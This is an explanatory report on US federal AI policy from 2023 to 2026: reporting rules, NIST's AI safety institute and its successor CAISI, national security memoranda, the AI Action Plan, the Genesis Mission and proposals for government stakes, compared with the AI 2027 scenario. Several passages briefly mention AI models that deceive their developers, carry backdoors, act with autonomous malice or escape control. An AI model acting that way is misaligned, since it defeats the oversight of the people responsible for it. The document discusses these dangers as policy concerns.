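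The agreements were narrower than the order in other ways. They covered two of the seven companies that had made promises in 2023. The announcement described access in terms of public release, so it is unclear whether the agreements would have covered a model that a company kept for its own researchers. Britain's agreement with OpenBrain in *AI 2027* has the same gap.

NIST was also short of money. In 2023, Anthropic publicly called for an additional $15 million for the agency's work on AI, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. The sum is small by federal standards, and Anthropic campaigned for it even though the company itself faced evaluation.

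### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

The Commerce Department issued its first mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. In September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a rule to turn this one-time survey into a permanent system under which companies would report every quarter.

A company would email the bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any training run or cluster it planned for the next six months that would exceed the thresholds. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop sending the emails. The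 bureau promised to keep the answers confidential.

The proposed technical conditions differed somewhat from Biden's:

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, links over 100 gigabits per second, one data center | More than 10^20 operations per second, links over 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |

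The bureau also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training a neural network, would count as two operations. A company that counted the pair as one would have reported half as much computing power. The definition of training included fine-tuning, the further training developers give a model after its initial run.

This system would have been adequate for a slow-moving industry. Large training runs need months of preparation, so the six-month forecast would probably have caught most of them. But a company that decided in May to start a run in June would not have had to report it until July 15, and its answers to the bureau's questions might not have arrived until mid-August or later. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain moves from Agent-2 to Agent-3 in less time than that.

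The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), was open for public comment until October 11, 2024. Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, and the bureau never issued a final rule.

### Did the order overreach?

Critics objected to the legal basis of the reporting duty and to its possible consequences. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, criticized Biden for basing the duty on the DPA, a Cold War defense law, in an order he justified largely by broad social harms such as discrimination and lost jobs. That description fits the order as a whole, but it fits section 4.2 less well because that section covers weapons, hacking and the security of model weights.

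The bureau based its legal argument on the text of the act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of the industries that supply national defense. The bureau reasoned that makers of aircraft, missiles and surveillance equipment already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It concluded that the government had to know who was building those models and whether the models were reliable and hard to sabotage. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, the official in charge of the bureau, presented the rule as a continuation of its long-running surveys of defense suppliers.

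The argument is weakest on biological weapons, because whether a chatbot can help an amateur make a pathogen has little to do with supplying the armed forces. The bureau answered that the defense industry must also prepare for adversaries who use such models. That reasoning would justify asking almost any technology company about almost any misuse. Still, asking questions is a much milder use of the act than the White House's plan in *AI 2027* to redistribute data centers, or the Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the act against Anthropic.

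The burden was light. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies, all of them wealthy, exceeded the thresholds, and that the new survey would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is roughly eight weeks of one employee's time at each.

The other objection concerned future regulation. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The usual reply, that Biden's officials were mainly collecting information, answers the claim that developers already faced heavy regulation but not the prediction that it would follow. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024) told its clients that the proposed rule would not by itself restrict their activities, but that the information collected could lead to further regulation.

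The order itself gave the critics some reason to predict more regulation. Biden told officials to make AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, or suitable parts of them, mandatory. That provision was about the operators of systems such as power grids, and he set out no similar path for the developers of frontier models. When Trump revoked the order, the government had only asked those developers questions.

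### The memorandum of October 2024

Biden's order also called for a memorandum on AI and national security. He signed the nearly 40-page memorandum on October 24, 2024, according to the think tank CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Its premise was that advances in frontier AI would matter greatly for national security "in the near future", according to the fact sheet in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024).

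Biden made AISI the government's main contact for AI developers on testing. AISI had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation", according to the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The tests would cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous malicious behavior, and the ability to automate the development of other dangerous models. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop the ability to run classified tests of models' hacking skills, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. AISI and the Energy Department would each report to the president at least once a year.

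Biden also said that if an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI should tell the developer and pass on recommendations for reducing the risk, which the developer could decline.

The espionage provisions were based on the judgment that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to obtain American AI. Intelligence officials had 90 days to review whether their priorities gave enough attention to such threats, and 180 days to list the most likely ways a foreign power could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. Biden directed the committee that screens foreign investments to consider whether a deal would give outsiders access to training methods or other secrets. His definition of "critical technical artifacts", things that would make a powerful system much cheaper to copy, included model weights.

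Biden shared Aschenbrenner's view of the threat and offered the companies "appropriate Government assistance". He did not impose security standards on them, require clearances for their staff or send federal personnel to guard their data centers.

Biden wanted the world's most advanced AI data centers to be in the United States. He told the White House chief of staff to coordinate faster permits for them and for the power plants, transmission lines and fiber cables they need. The Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had to consider large-scale AI whenever they built or renovated computing facilities. The Energy Department was also to start a pilot project on spreading the training and use of frontier-scale AI across several computing sites and data sources. These steps were meant to help private companies build and to give agencies some computing capacity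 of their own, but none resembled a central government project to build AGI. The Commerce Department handled chip exports separately, in a January 2025 rule.

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), a companion to the memorandum, set limits on military and intelligence uses of AI. These limits applied to government agencies but not to AI developers. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. They also could not remove humans from the steps critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

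A second group of uses, such as identifying someone as a suspected terrorist, remained legal but required a risk assessment, realistic testing and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these requirements for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if meeting them would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer could not waive the outright prohibitions, but several of those covered only conduct that was already unlawful. The framework left autonomous weapons to an existing Defense Department directive.

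### What officials knew by late 2024

The three dangers that Biden's October 2023 executive order gave as examples are the same ones that alarm people in *AI 2027*. The scenario came later and could draw on the order, so the overlap is weak evidence of foresight. But it is evidence against the idea that Washington had not thought about such dangers in 2024.

Officials differed from Aschenbrenner most on speed, though they saw the same trends. In the memorandum, Biden cited better algorithms, more efficient hardware, rising investment and larger data sets, and found little sign that these were slowing. But he concluded only that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose", and he asked agencies for annual reports over at least the next five years. Someone who expected AGI by 2027 would hardly have planned that way. The record contradicts any complaint that officials had no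 idea of the risks, but the memorandum is evidence for the narrower complaint that they did not expect the risks to arrive within three years.

Although the White House was paying attention to AI, Biden acknowledged a "shortfall of AI-relevant talent within Government" and told agencies to revise their hiring rules. He also observed that the field's recent transformation had happened mostly outside government. He could not appropriate money by executive order, so when he told the Energy Department in 2023 to carry out a plan for testing models, he had to limit the instruction to what the law and the department's existing funds allowed.

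The memorandum's timing made all this harder. Biden left office 88 days after signing it, so even the 90-day tasks came due under his successor. AISI's deadline for testing two frontier models fell in April 2025, and its first annual report to the president was due in July.

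## The 2025 revocation and the AI Action Plan

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, along with 77 other Biden presidential actions. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) gives it a single line, 59th in the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons concern diversity programs, the border, climate policy and regulation in general, and he did not say what was wrong with the AI order.

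Three days later, Trump issued Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he called some existing AI policies barriers to innovation and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan and told them to start reviewing everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.

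This review required officials to find actions that conflicted with the new policy, or might obstruct it, and then suspend, revise or rescind them. That is narrower than Klare's account, which says Trump told officials to terminate all of Biden's measures for regulating advanced AI models. Someone who wanted to keep a Biden-era program could argue that it helped America stay ahead, which was not hard to argue for a program that tested models for security risks.

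### What the revocation ended

The revocation mainly ended companies' duty to report to the Commerce Department on their most powerful models, but the legal powers behind that duty survived. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to require the reports, and Trump could not revoke a statute by executive order. The Bureau of Industry and Security had also planned to add the quarterly reports to its existing regulations on industrial surveys, which did not depend on Biden's AI order. The emergency powers that Biden cited for his cloud-computing rules were still available too, because Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the national emergency over malicious hacking remained in effect. A later president could therefore restore either measure without a new law, as long as the underlying act had not expired.

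The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* judged in January 2025 that the revocation made little practical difference, because agencies had essentially finished the tasks Biden set them. That is fair for one-time tasks such as writing guidance, but not for the reporting duty, which was useful only if it continued. Officials could not learn from a survey sent in January 2024 what a company would be training two years later.

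Trump replaced the rules on the government's own use of AI instead of abolishing them. He gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos, and it issued the new versions on April 3, ten days late. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, test systems before using them and take extra care with "high-impact" uses. Joshua Geltzer, formerly legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, found "a lot of continuity" in the memos on the Just Security podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, and as a Biden appointee he had no obvious reason to play down the differences. But the memos exempt the military and the intelligence agencies and place no general duties on AI developers.

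### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

Trump did not mention the AI Safety Institute in Executive Order 14179, so its future was unclear for several months. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" for too long.

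The tasks he assigned CAISI were closer to AISI's than this suggests. CAISI stayed inside NIST. Like AISI, it would be the industry's main contact in government for testing and would sign voluntary agreements with developers. It would also lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the institute's core mission continued under a new name.

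Lutnick changed the emphasis by telling CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He did not mention autonomous malicious behavior or the automated development of other dangerous models, which were both on Biden's 2024 list of tests and are the central dangers in *AI 2027*. His wording does not exclude them, but a small testing body will probably start with the risks its secretary has named. He also added work on foreign systems, including searches for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave), and told CAISI to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

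*AI 2027*, published two months before the announcement, assumes that the institute still exists in January 2027. This was uncertain in April 2025, because the administration could have closed the institute. So far the institute has survived, but under a different name from the one in the scenario.

### The 2024 memorandum stayed in force

Biden's national security memorandum, NSM-25, is not on the January 20 list, although the list includes eleven memoranda, among them one by which Biden had revoked a national security memorandum from Trump's first term. Trump instead ordered a review of Biden's national security memoranda, including NSM-25, and gave his national security adviser 45 days, until March 6, to recommend which ones to rescind.

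Shaw (2025) had pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day. In April 2025 the host of the Just Security podcast described it as "still in place", and Geltzer said people would have to wait for the results of the review.

The best evidence that NSM-25 outlasted Biden's order is NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, which "hereby rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Trump would not have needed to rescind NSM-25 if it had lapsed with the order. It therefore bound federal agencies, at least on paper, for more than 16 months of his second term. AISI's April 2025 deadline for testing two frontier models still stood, and presumably so did Biden's limits on military uses of AI.

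The agencies' response to the policy is harder to establish. Officials were working for a president who had described existing AI policies as barriers, and they knew that his adviser was reviewing this one, so few would have hurried to meet its deadlines.

Experts disagreed about how much changed when Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) accuses Biden of burdening agencies with "ideological mandates" and leaving them dependent on single vendors. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change and points especially to the emphasis on human commanders' responsibility. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum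 Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that Trump told agencies to respect constitutional rights but gave them little information on how to do so. Horowitz and EPIC can both be right, since a president can keep a principle and drop the detailed rules that put it into practice.

The larger change for AI developers is in testing. Trump's memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary and gives no task to CAISI, a civilian body. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes the new approach as bringing testing in-house.

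### The Action Plan's three pillars

The White House released its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, one day after the 180-day deadline. Trump signed three executive orders alongside it, covering ideological neutrality in the AI that agencies buy, data center permits and AI exports. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), officials expected to carry out the plan within six to twelve months. The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies, so it placed no requirements on developers.

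The plan's first pillar is faster innovation. The White House wanted agencies to find and remove regulations that hinder AI, and to reopen Federal Trade Commission cases from the Biden years that might burden the industry. It also wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The second pillar is infrastructure, meaning data centers, electricity, chip factories and the workers to build them. The third is diplomacy and security. The government would help American companies sell complete AI systems to allies and would resist Chinese influence in international bodies.

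The White House's AI Action Plan encouraged open-source models and let developers decide whether to release their models openly. This was nearly the opposite of the restrictions Scott Alexander had predicted three months earlier. He expected restrictions only once AI mastered hacking, which had not yet happened, so his prediction hasn't failed, but federal policy was further from such restrictions than he might have hoped.

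Other passages in the AI Action Plan suggest that the White House wanted to do more than deregulate. The plan acknowledges that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" and recommends that the government evaluate frontier models for them. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) lists the section on evaluating these risks first. CAISI, whose survival had been uncertain in the spring, appears in at least a dozen recommendations. The plan also suggests that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

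The AI Action Plan also acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood" and that developers often can't explain a particular output. It proposes a program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. The stated reason is that the armed forces cannot rely on a system in life-and-death situations if nobody can predict what it will do. The same research could help detect a model that deceives its developer, but the interpretability passage does not mention that danger.

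The White House wanted CAISI and industry to prepare standards and "fly-away kits" for teams that respond to AI failures. It also wanted the cybersecurity agency CISA to add AI to its instructions for handling incidents, and the Department of Homeland Security to set up a center for sharing information about AI threats. These proposals are about keeping critical services running when an AI system breaks or comes under attack, whereas the officials in *AI 2027* plan for an escaped AI.

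Two less prominent recommendations come closer to *AI 2027*. Defense, homeland security and intelligence officials were to help leading developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal insiders, and the Pentagon was to arrange priority access to private computing power in a national emergency. Unlike the scenario's White House, the real administration wanted to agree on this access in advance, and wanted the computing power for the military instead of for one leading company.

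### What agencies had done a year later

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) is the most detailed public audit. It divides the plan into 103 recommendations and gives their status as of August 27, 2026:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partially implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

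Agencies had done at least some visible work on about two-thirds of the recommendations, but officials had expected to finish the list by then. "Completed" is also a modest standard, because the Wilson Center counted a recommendation as complete once an agency had produced the relevant public administrative output. It found that agencies did best where they only had to publish something, and worst where they needed construction, appropriations or agreement with companies and other governments. The last category in the table may include secret work as well as recommendations that nobody had started on. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* is more positive and reports that several recommendations had become working programs.

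Evaluation is among the better results. CAISI published assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on a preliminary assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The Wilson Center took these as proof of a working evaluation function, but could not find out how other agencies use the results. The scenarios depend on what officials know about unreleased American models, and public reports on Chinese models don't show this. CAISI expanded its voluntary agreements with American developers in 2026.

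The security record is mixed. NIST drafted an analysis of threats to the computing environments in AI data centers, with basic recommendations. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons opened its first enterprise cloud cleared for secret nuclear data but published no figures on its use. On national security, the Wilson Center gave the most weight to CAISI's evaluations and to two presidential memoranda, NSPM-11 and another on cloud security. Memoranda consist mostly of instructions, so these two are evidence of intent more than of results.

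Biosecurity had advanced least. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a 2024 framework from the Biden administration already required researchers with federal life-science funding to use suppliers that attest to screening their orders. The Action Plan called for real enforcement and a way for suppliers to warn one another about suspicious customers. The auditors found neither. The Biden framework was still the safeguard in place in August 2026, even though both administrations had named biological weapons as a leading danger of AI.

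For workers, the Labor Department published a framework for AI literacy, opened an apprenticeship website and announced about $50 million in retraining grants, or roughly 30 cents for each member of the American labor force. In *AI 2027*, the White House also offers job training, in August 2027, when AI is already doing most AI research. The real government started earlier, but its program is far too small for job losses on the scale the scenario describes.

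### Was the government passive in 2025?

Klare describes early Trump policy as giving technology firms "a relatively free hand", which suggests the kind of passive government that scenarios with unsupervised companies depend on. This is accurate for binding rules, since neither Trump's January orders nor the Action Plan required any developer to report, test or delay a model.

The other reading is that the administration dropped general rules and kept the security functions. Steptoe's *The Trump Administration's AI Agenda* recounts that Vice President JD Vance, speaking in Paris in February 2025, promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. That promise fits this reading well, as do the survival of AISI and NSM-25 and the security passages of the Action Plan.

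Trump ended the reporting duty on his first day, although it served a security function, but kept fairly general safeguards on how civilian agencies use AI. He dropped the measures that compelled developers to act. Those that survived applied to agencies, came with federal money or needed a company's consent, with export controls on chips as the main exception.

CISA was supposed to prepare for AI incidents under the Action Plan, but the Brennan Center reports that the administration cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

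In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives the government an unchecked assurance about Agent-1, a scene that can be compared with what happened in 2025. The real government had a body whose job included checking such claims, so the scenario somewhat understates official awareness. The scenario is correct that the government had no legal power to require a test.

Most of the scenario's later assumptions concern dates that have not yet arrived, so an interpretation of 2025 can only make them more or less likely. If the government was simply passive, a president is more likely to refuse to nationalize the leading company and to ignore its rivals' demand for binding rules. Officials are also more likely to learn about a new model only because its developer decides to tell them.

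If the government kept its security functions, some officials are more likely to be ready to understand such a briefing, and to be alarmed by hacking in particular. It is also easier to imagine federal security staff working inside an AI company, since the Action Plan already offered help against spies. That help was voluntary, though, whereas the clearances in *AI 2027* are a condition of OpenBrain's contract.

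Neither reading helps much in judging whether the Pentagon would hire the leading company, redistribute computing power or gain a share in managing the company. Neither directly supports Aschenbrenner's Project. A quiet 2025 fits equally well with the late, sudden mobilization he forecast and with a government that never mobilizes.

The two readings grew closer in 2026. Whitford and Dress (2026) write in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that advances in hacking and autonomy made the plan's attention to security look prescient, but that the White House's response had departed from the plan. Trump's order of June 2, 2026, gave agencies some tasks similar to those in the Biden order he had revoked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

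## What the government built instead of a central AI project

In 2025 and 2026, the federal government made land and permits easier to get for AI development, promoted a private data-center venture, and started a large science program called the Genesis Mission. Unlike the government in Aschenbrenner's Project and in the merger in *AI 2027*, it did not publicly take charge of any leading company's research. How close these efforts come to a central project depends on who owns the computers, who trains the models, and who can order the training to stop.

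### Federal land and faster permits

AI companies have plenty of money for data centers but often wait years for electricity and permits. Six days before he left office, Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to choose federal sites that companies could lease for AI data centers. Trump later revoked that order but kept the leasing plan. In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites, and in July it picked four to start with: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. At Oak Ridge, where the government enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project, it would lease land to companies.

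Trump's order on data center permits, signed on July 23, 2025, the day the Action Plan came out, covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or cost at least $500 million, among others. He told agencies to exempt more of these projects from full environmental review and to put them on an existing fast track for large infrastructure. He also told the Commerce Department to offer financial support, such as loans, grants and tax incentives. The order can speed up only federal permitting, so a company that builds on private land still depends on the local utility and on state and county officials.

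A company that leases a federal site pays for the data center, owns or rents the computers and chooses what to train. The government could write conditions about training into a lease, but Trump did not ask for any in his order.

### The president's part in Stargate

On January 21, 2025, Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank at the White House, where they announced Stargate, a new company that planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion. Its first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, although the sum and the setting made it look like a national project. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Trump's contribution was a promise to use emergency declarations to help the companies, mainly in generating enough electricity.

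Work on Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, began in 2024, before Trump's second term. The developer Crusoe put up the buildings, and Oracle installed the computers and rents them to OpenAI. OpenAI trains its models there and decides when to stop training them.

Aschenbrenner expected Congress to supply trillions of dollars for chips and power. Private investors have been willing to pay for much of this, as with Stargate, so the companies have less need of a federal partner. But private funding doesn't address his main arguments for the Project, which concern command, security, safety and diplomacy.

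### The Genesis Mission

Trump came closest to the language of a central project on November 24, 2025, when he ordered the Genesis Mission, a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). McKenzie (2025) reported that members of the administration also compared it to the Apollo program. The Energy Department leads the mission, whose stated goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

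The Genesis Mission exists mostly to apply AI to other sciences, such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology, materials and quantum computing, whereas the Manhattan Project existed to build a weapon that nobody had. Its core is a platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories. Researchers could use the platform to have an AI agent propose new materials, test them in simulations and send the best candidates to a robotic laboratory. They could then use the results to improve the AI model.

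Trump gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the available computing power, and 270 days (until August 21, 2026) to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge. He made the work subject to available appropriations.

In July 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) described an effort to which several agencies were contributing. Five billion dollars is a lot for a science program but only 1% of what Stargate's founders said they would spend. Money may also be tight inside the department. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, has had to answer reports that his office was diverting research funds to it.

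The Department of Energy has spread the work widely, choosing 297 projects by October 2026, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department uses "super intelligence" to mean AI used in science, which has little to do with the superintelligence that Aschenbrenner wants the state to command. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports a $293 million funding round and 278 initial team awards, or about $1 million per team. Companies were the most common participants, ahead of universities, national laboratories and nonprofits.

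The Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. In October 2026 eleven partners promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from the chipmaker AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, Wilkinson reports. Computing credits let scientists use a company's machines for free, but the company still owns the machines.

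Experts from all 17 national laboratories are developing a shared library of scientific models and agents with industry, according to the Department of Energy's *models team fact sheet*. For other models, the department relies on small American companies that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that one such company, Reflection AI, will provide models at the national laboratories.

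Another, the startup Arcee, is working with the department to build Genesis-Science-1, an open model named after the department's Genesis Mission. In a statement published by Argonne National Laboratory, Gil described the model as "answerable to the scientists" of the national laboratories. But Arcee found the computing power and is training the model, according to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026).

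Trump's order covered data security, intellectual property and the vetting of outside users in some detail, but gave the energy secretary no power to start, pause or end a private company's training run. OpenAI can therefore give the mission $200 million worth of help and still make every decision about its next model.

### Proposals for a public shareholding

The government could also try to gain influence over AI companies by owning part of them. In August 2025, for example, the administration converted federal support for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10%. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

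On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). One proposal was for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further.

In early July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that the leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A few days later, PYMNTS reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

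Trump was still undecided about taking stakes in the leading AI companies when *TIME* interviewed him on September 28. He said he would not nationalize them, but when the interviewers asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He boasted that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

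In October Anthropic pledged at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). Politicians and AI executives had also suggested a sovereign wealth fund, but some of the biggest public pension plans are likely to profit from the AI boom long before any such proposal is carried out, according to Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*.

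Even a completed deal might have changed little about how the companies develop AI. A 5% shareholder cannot halt a training run, and on the terms the government accepted at Intel, it would not have had a board seat. Trump described the shares as an investment. In *AI 2027*, the government gets its share of control more directly, by amending a contract.

Trump's refusal to nationalize the AI companies matches the scenario, where the president also refuses, in February 2027. But the fictional president decides after a briefing on a dangerous model, whereas Trump was answering a journalist. When TIME (2026) asked about AI safety, he warned that regulation could put companies out of business and said the country was "winning against the world by a lot". A president who believes the country is that far ahead has little reason to take over its AI companies.

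### How likely a government-led project seemed to forecasters

*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both include government involvement in a story without giving it a probability. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes an attempt to estimate that probability. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy for a three-hour online workshop. The experts had worked at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory.

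The organizers first defined the AI system in question as one that makes leading researchers ten times faster at improving AI algorithms and designs, and called it AIR-10. In principle, one could test for it by giving some research teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system. If judges who didn't know which teams had used the system found the results equally good, it would qualify. AIR-10 is close to what Aschenbrenner means by AGI, which he expects to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year.

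A project counts as government-led only if the government controls training, acquires the finished model, and can deploy it as it sees fit. Controlling training means deciding whether and when to start or stop developing the model. A company may do the daily work and keep a copy. If the president could halt a company's training run at any time but never did, and the company then released the model itself, the project would not count because the government never acquired the model. A law forcing companies to hand over any militarily important model after training would not make their projects government-led either, because the government would not have controlled the training.

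The organizers asked participants to suppose that someone in the United States develops AIR-10 by the end of 2035, and to estimate the chance that a government-led project does it first. The average of their median estimates was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%, but the groups were so small that one or two people could account for much of the gap.

Participants also gave a range that they were supposed to be 90% sure contained the estimate an ideally rational and informed forecaster would give. The average range was 11% to 61%, so the workshop's results are compatible with a project being very unlikely or more likely than not.

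They divided the 34% among five kinds of project:

| Form of project | Average probability |
|---|---:|
| The government coordinates several laboratories | 14% |
| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds it | 4% |
| The government nationalizes a company's project midway | 4% |
| The government legally compels a company to build it | 3% |

Four participants thought the government would avoid picking a winner among the companies and so would prefer to coordinate several of them. Three thought the political climate was against nationalization, and one worried that it might lead many employees to resign in protest.

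The organizers also showed participants 35 earlier American technologies. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects in the set but only 23% of the past advances in AI, so the forecast depends a lot on which group AGI resembles more. Giving all five categories of technology equal weight produced an estimate of 59%. The participants' final estimates were well below that and had changed little during the workshop. I would expect that of experts with settled views, but it also means the discussion did little to resolve their disagreement.

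The 34% covers the years to 2035 and assumes that AIR-10 arrives in that time, so it is not a probability for Aschenbrenner's forecast. The participants' reasons are more useful for judging his dates. Aschenbrenner expects the government to step in as AGI approaches, but four participants said a government-led project would be less likely if AIR-10 came within a few years, because the government would not be ready.

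### Genesis under the same definition

The workshop's definition also makes it possible to say what Genesis lacks. The table adds Stargate and the federal sites for comparison.

| Effort | Who owns the computers | Who trains the models | Who can stop the training | Does the government acquire the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leased federal sites | The tenant or its suppliers | The tenant | The tenant | No |
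| Stargate | Private companies | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
| Laboratory-built science models | The Energy Department and cloud companies | National laboratories, with industry | The Energy Department | Yes |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Arcee or its suppliers | Arcee | Arcee, subject to its agreement with the department | Yes, as can anyone else |
| Partners' frontier models | Private companies | The companies | The companies | No, it gets access |

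The models that the laboratories build for themselves probably meet both parts of the definition, but they fall short on capability, since a model that predicts plasma behavior does not speed up AI research tenfold. The government will acquire Genesis-Science-1 because it will be available to everyone, but Arcee runs the training. The frontier models of partners such as OpenAI come closest to AIR-10, but the government neither controls their training nor has the models.

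The government therefore has control where it matters least in the scenarios. If Congress multiplied the budget for Genesis in its present form by ten, it could pay for thousands more science projects, but the companies would still decide what to train next.

### Could a project still come by 2028?

Nothing like Aschenbrenner's Project is publicly visible in December 2026, though his forecast has about two years left. A small classified effort could already exist, but a project on the scale he describes would be very hard to hide.

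The best argument that he may still be right is that Genesis has made a central project easier to start. The Energy Department has agreements with most of the leading developers, rules for vetting outside researchers, sites for data centers and a director who reports to the secretary. If China appeared to be overtaking the United States, or an AI system caused a disaster, the president could build on these. One workshop participant noted that a consortium might not need government money, just coordination, in which case the president would not have to wait for Congress.

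In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Trump has rejected nationalization, but Aschenbrenner's version of the Project does not require it.

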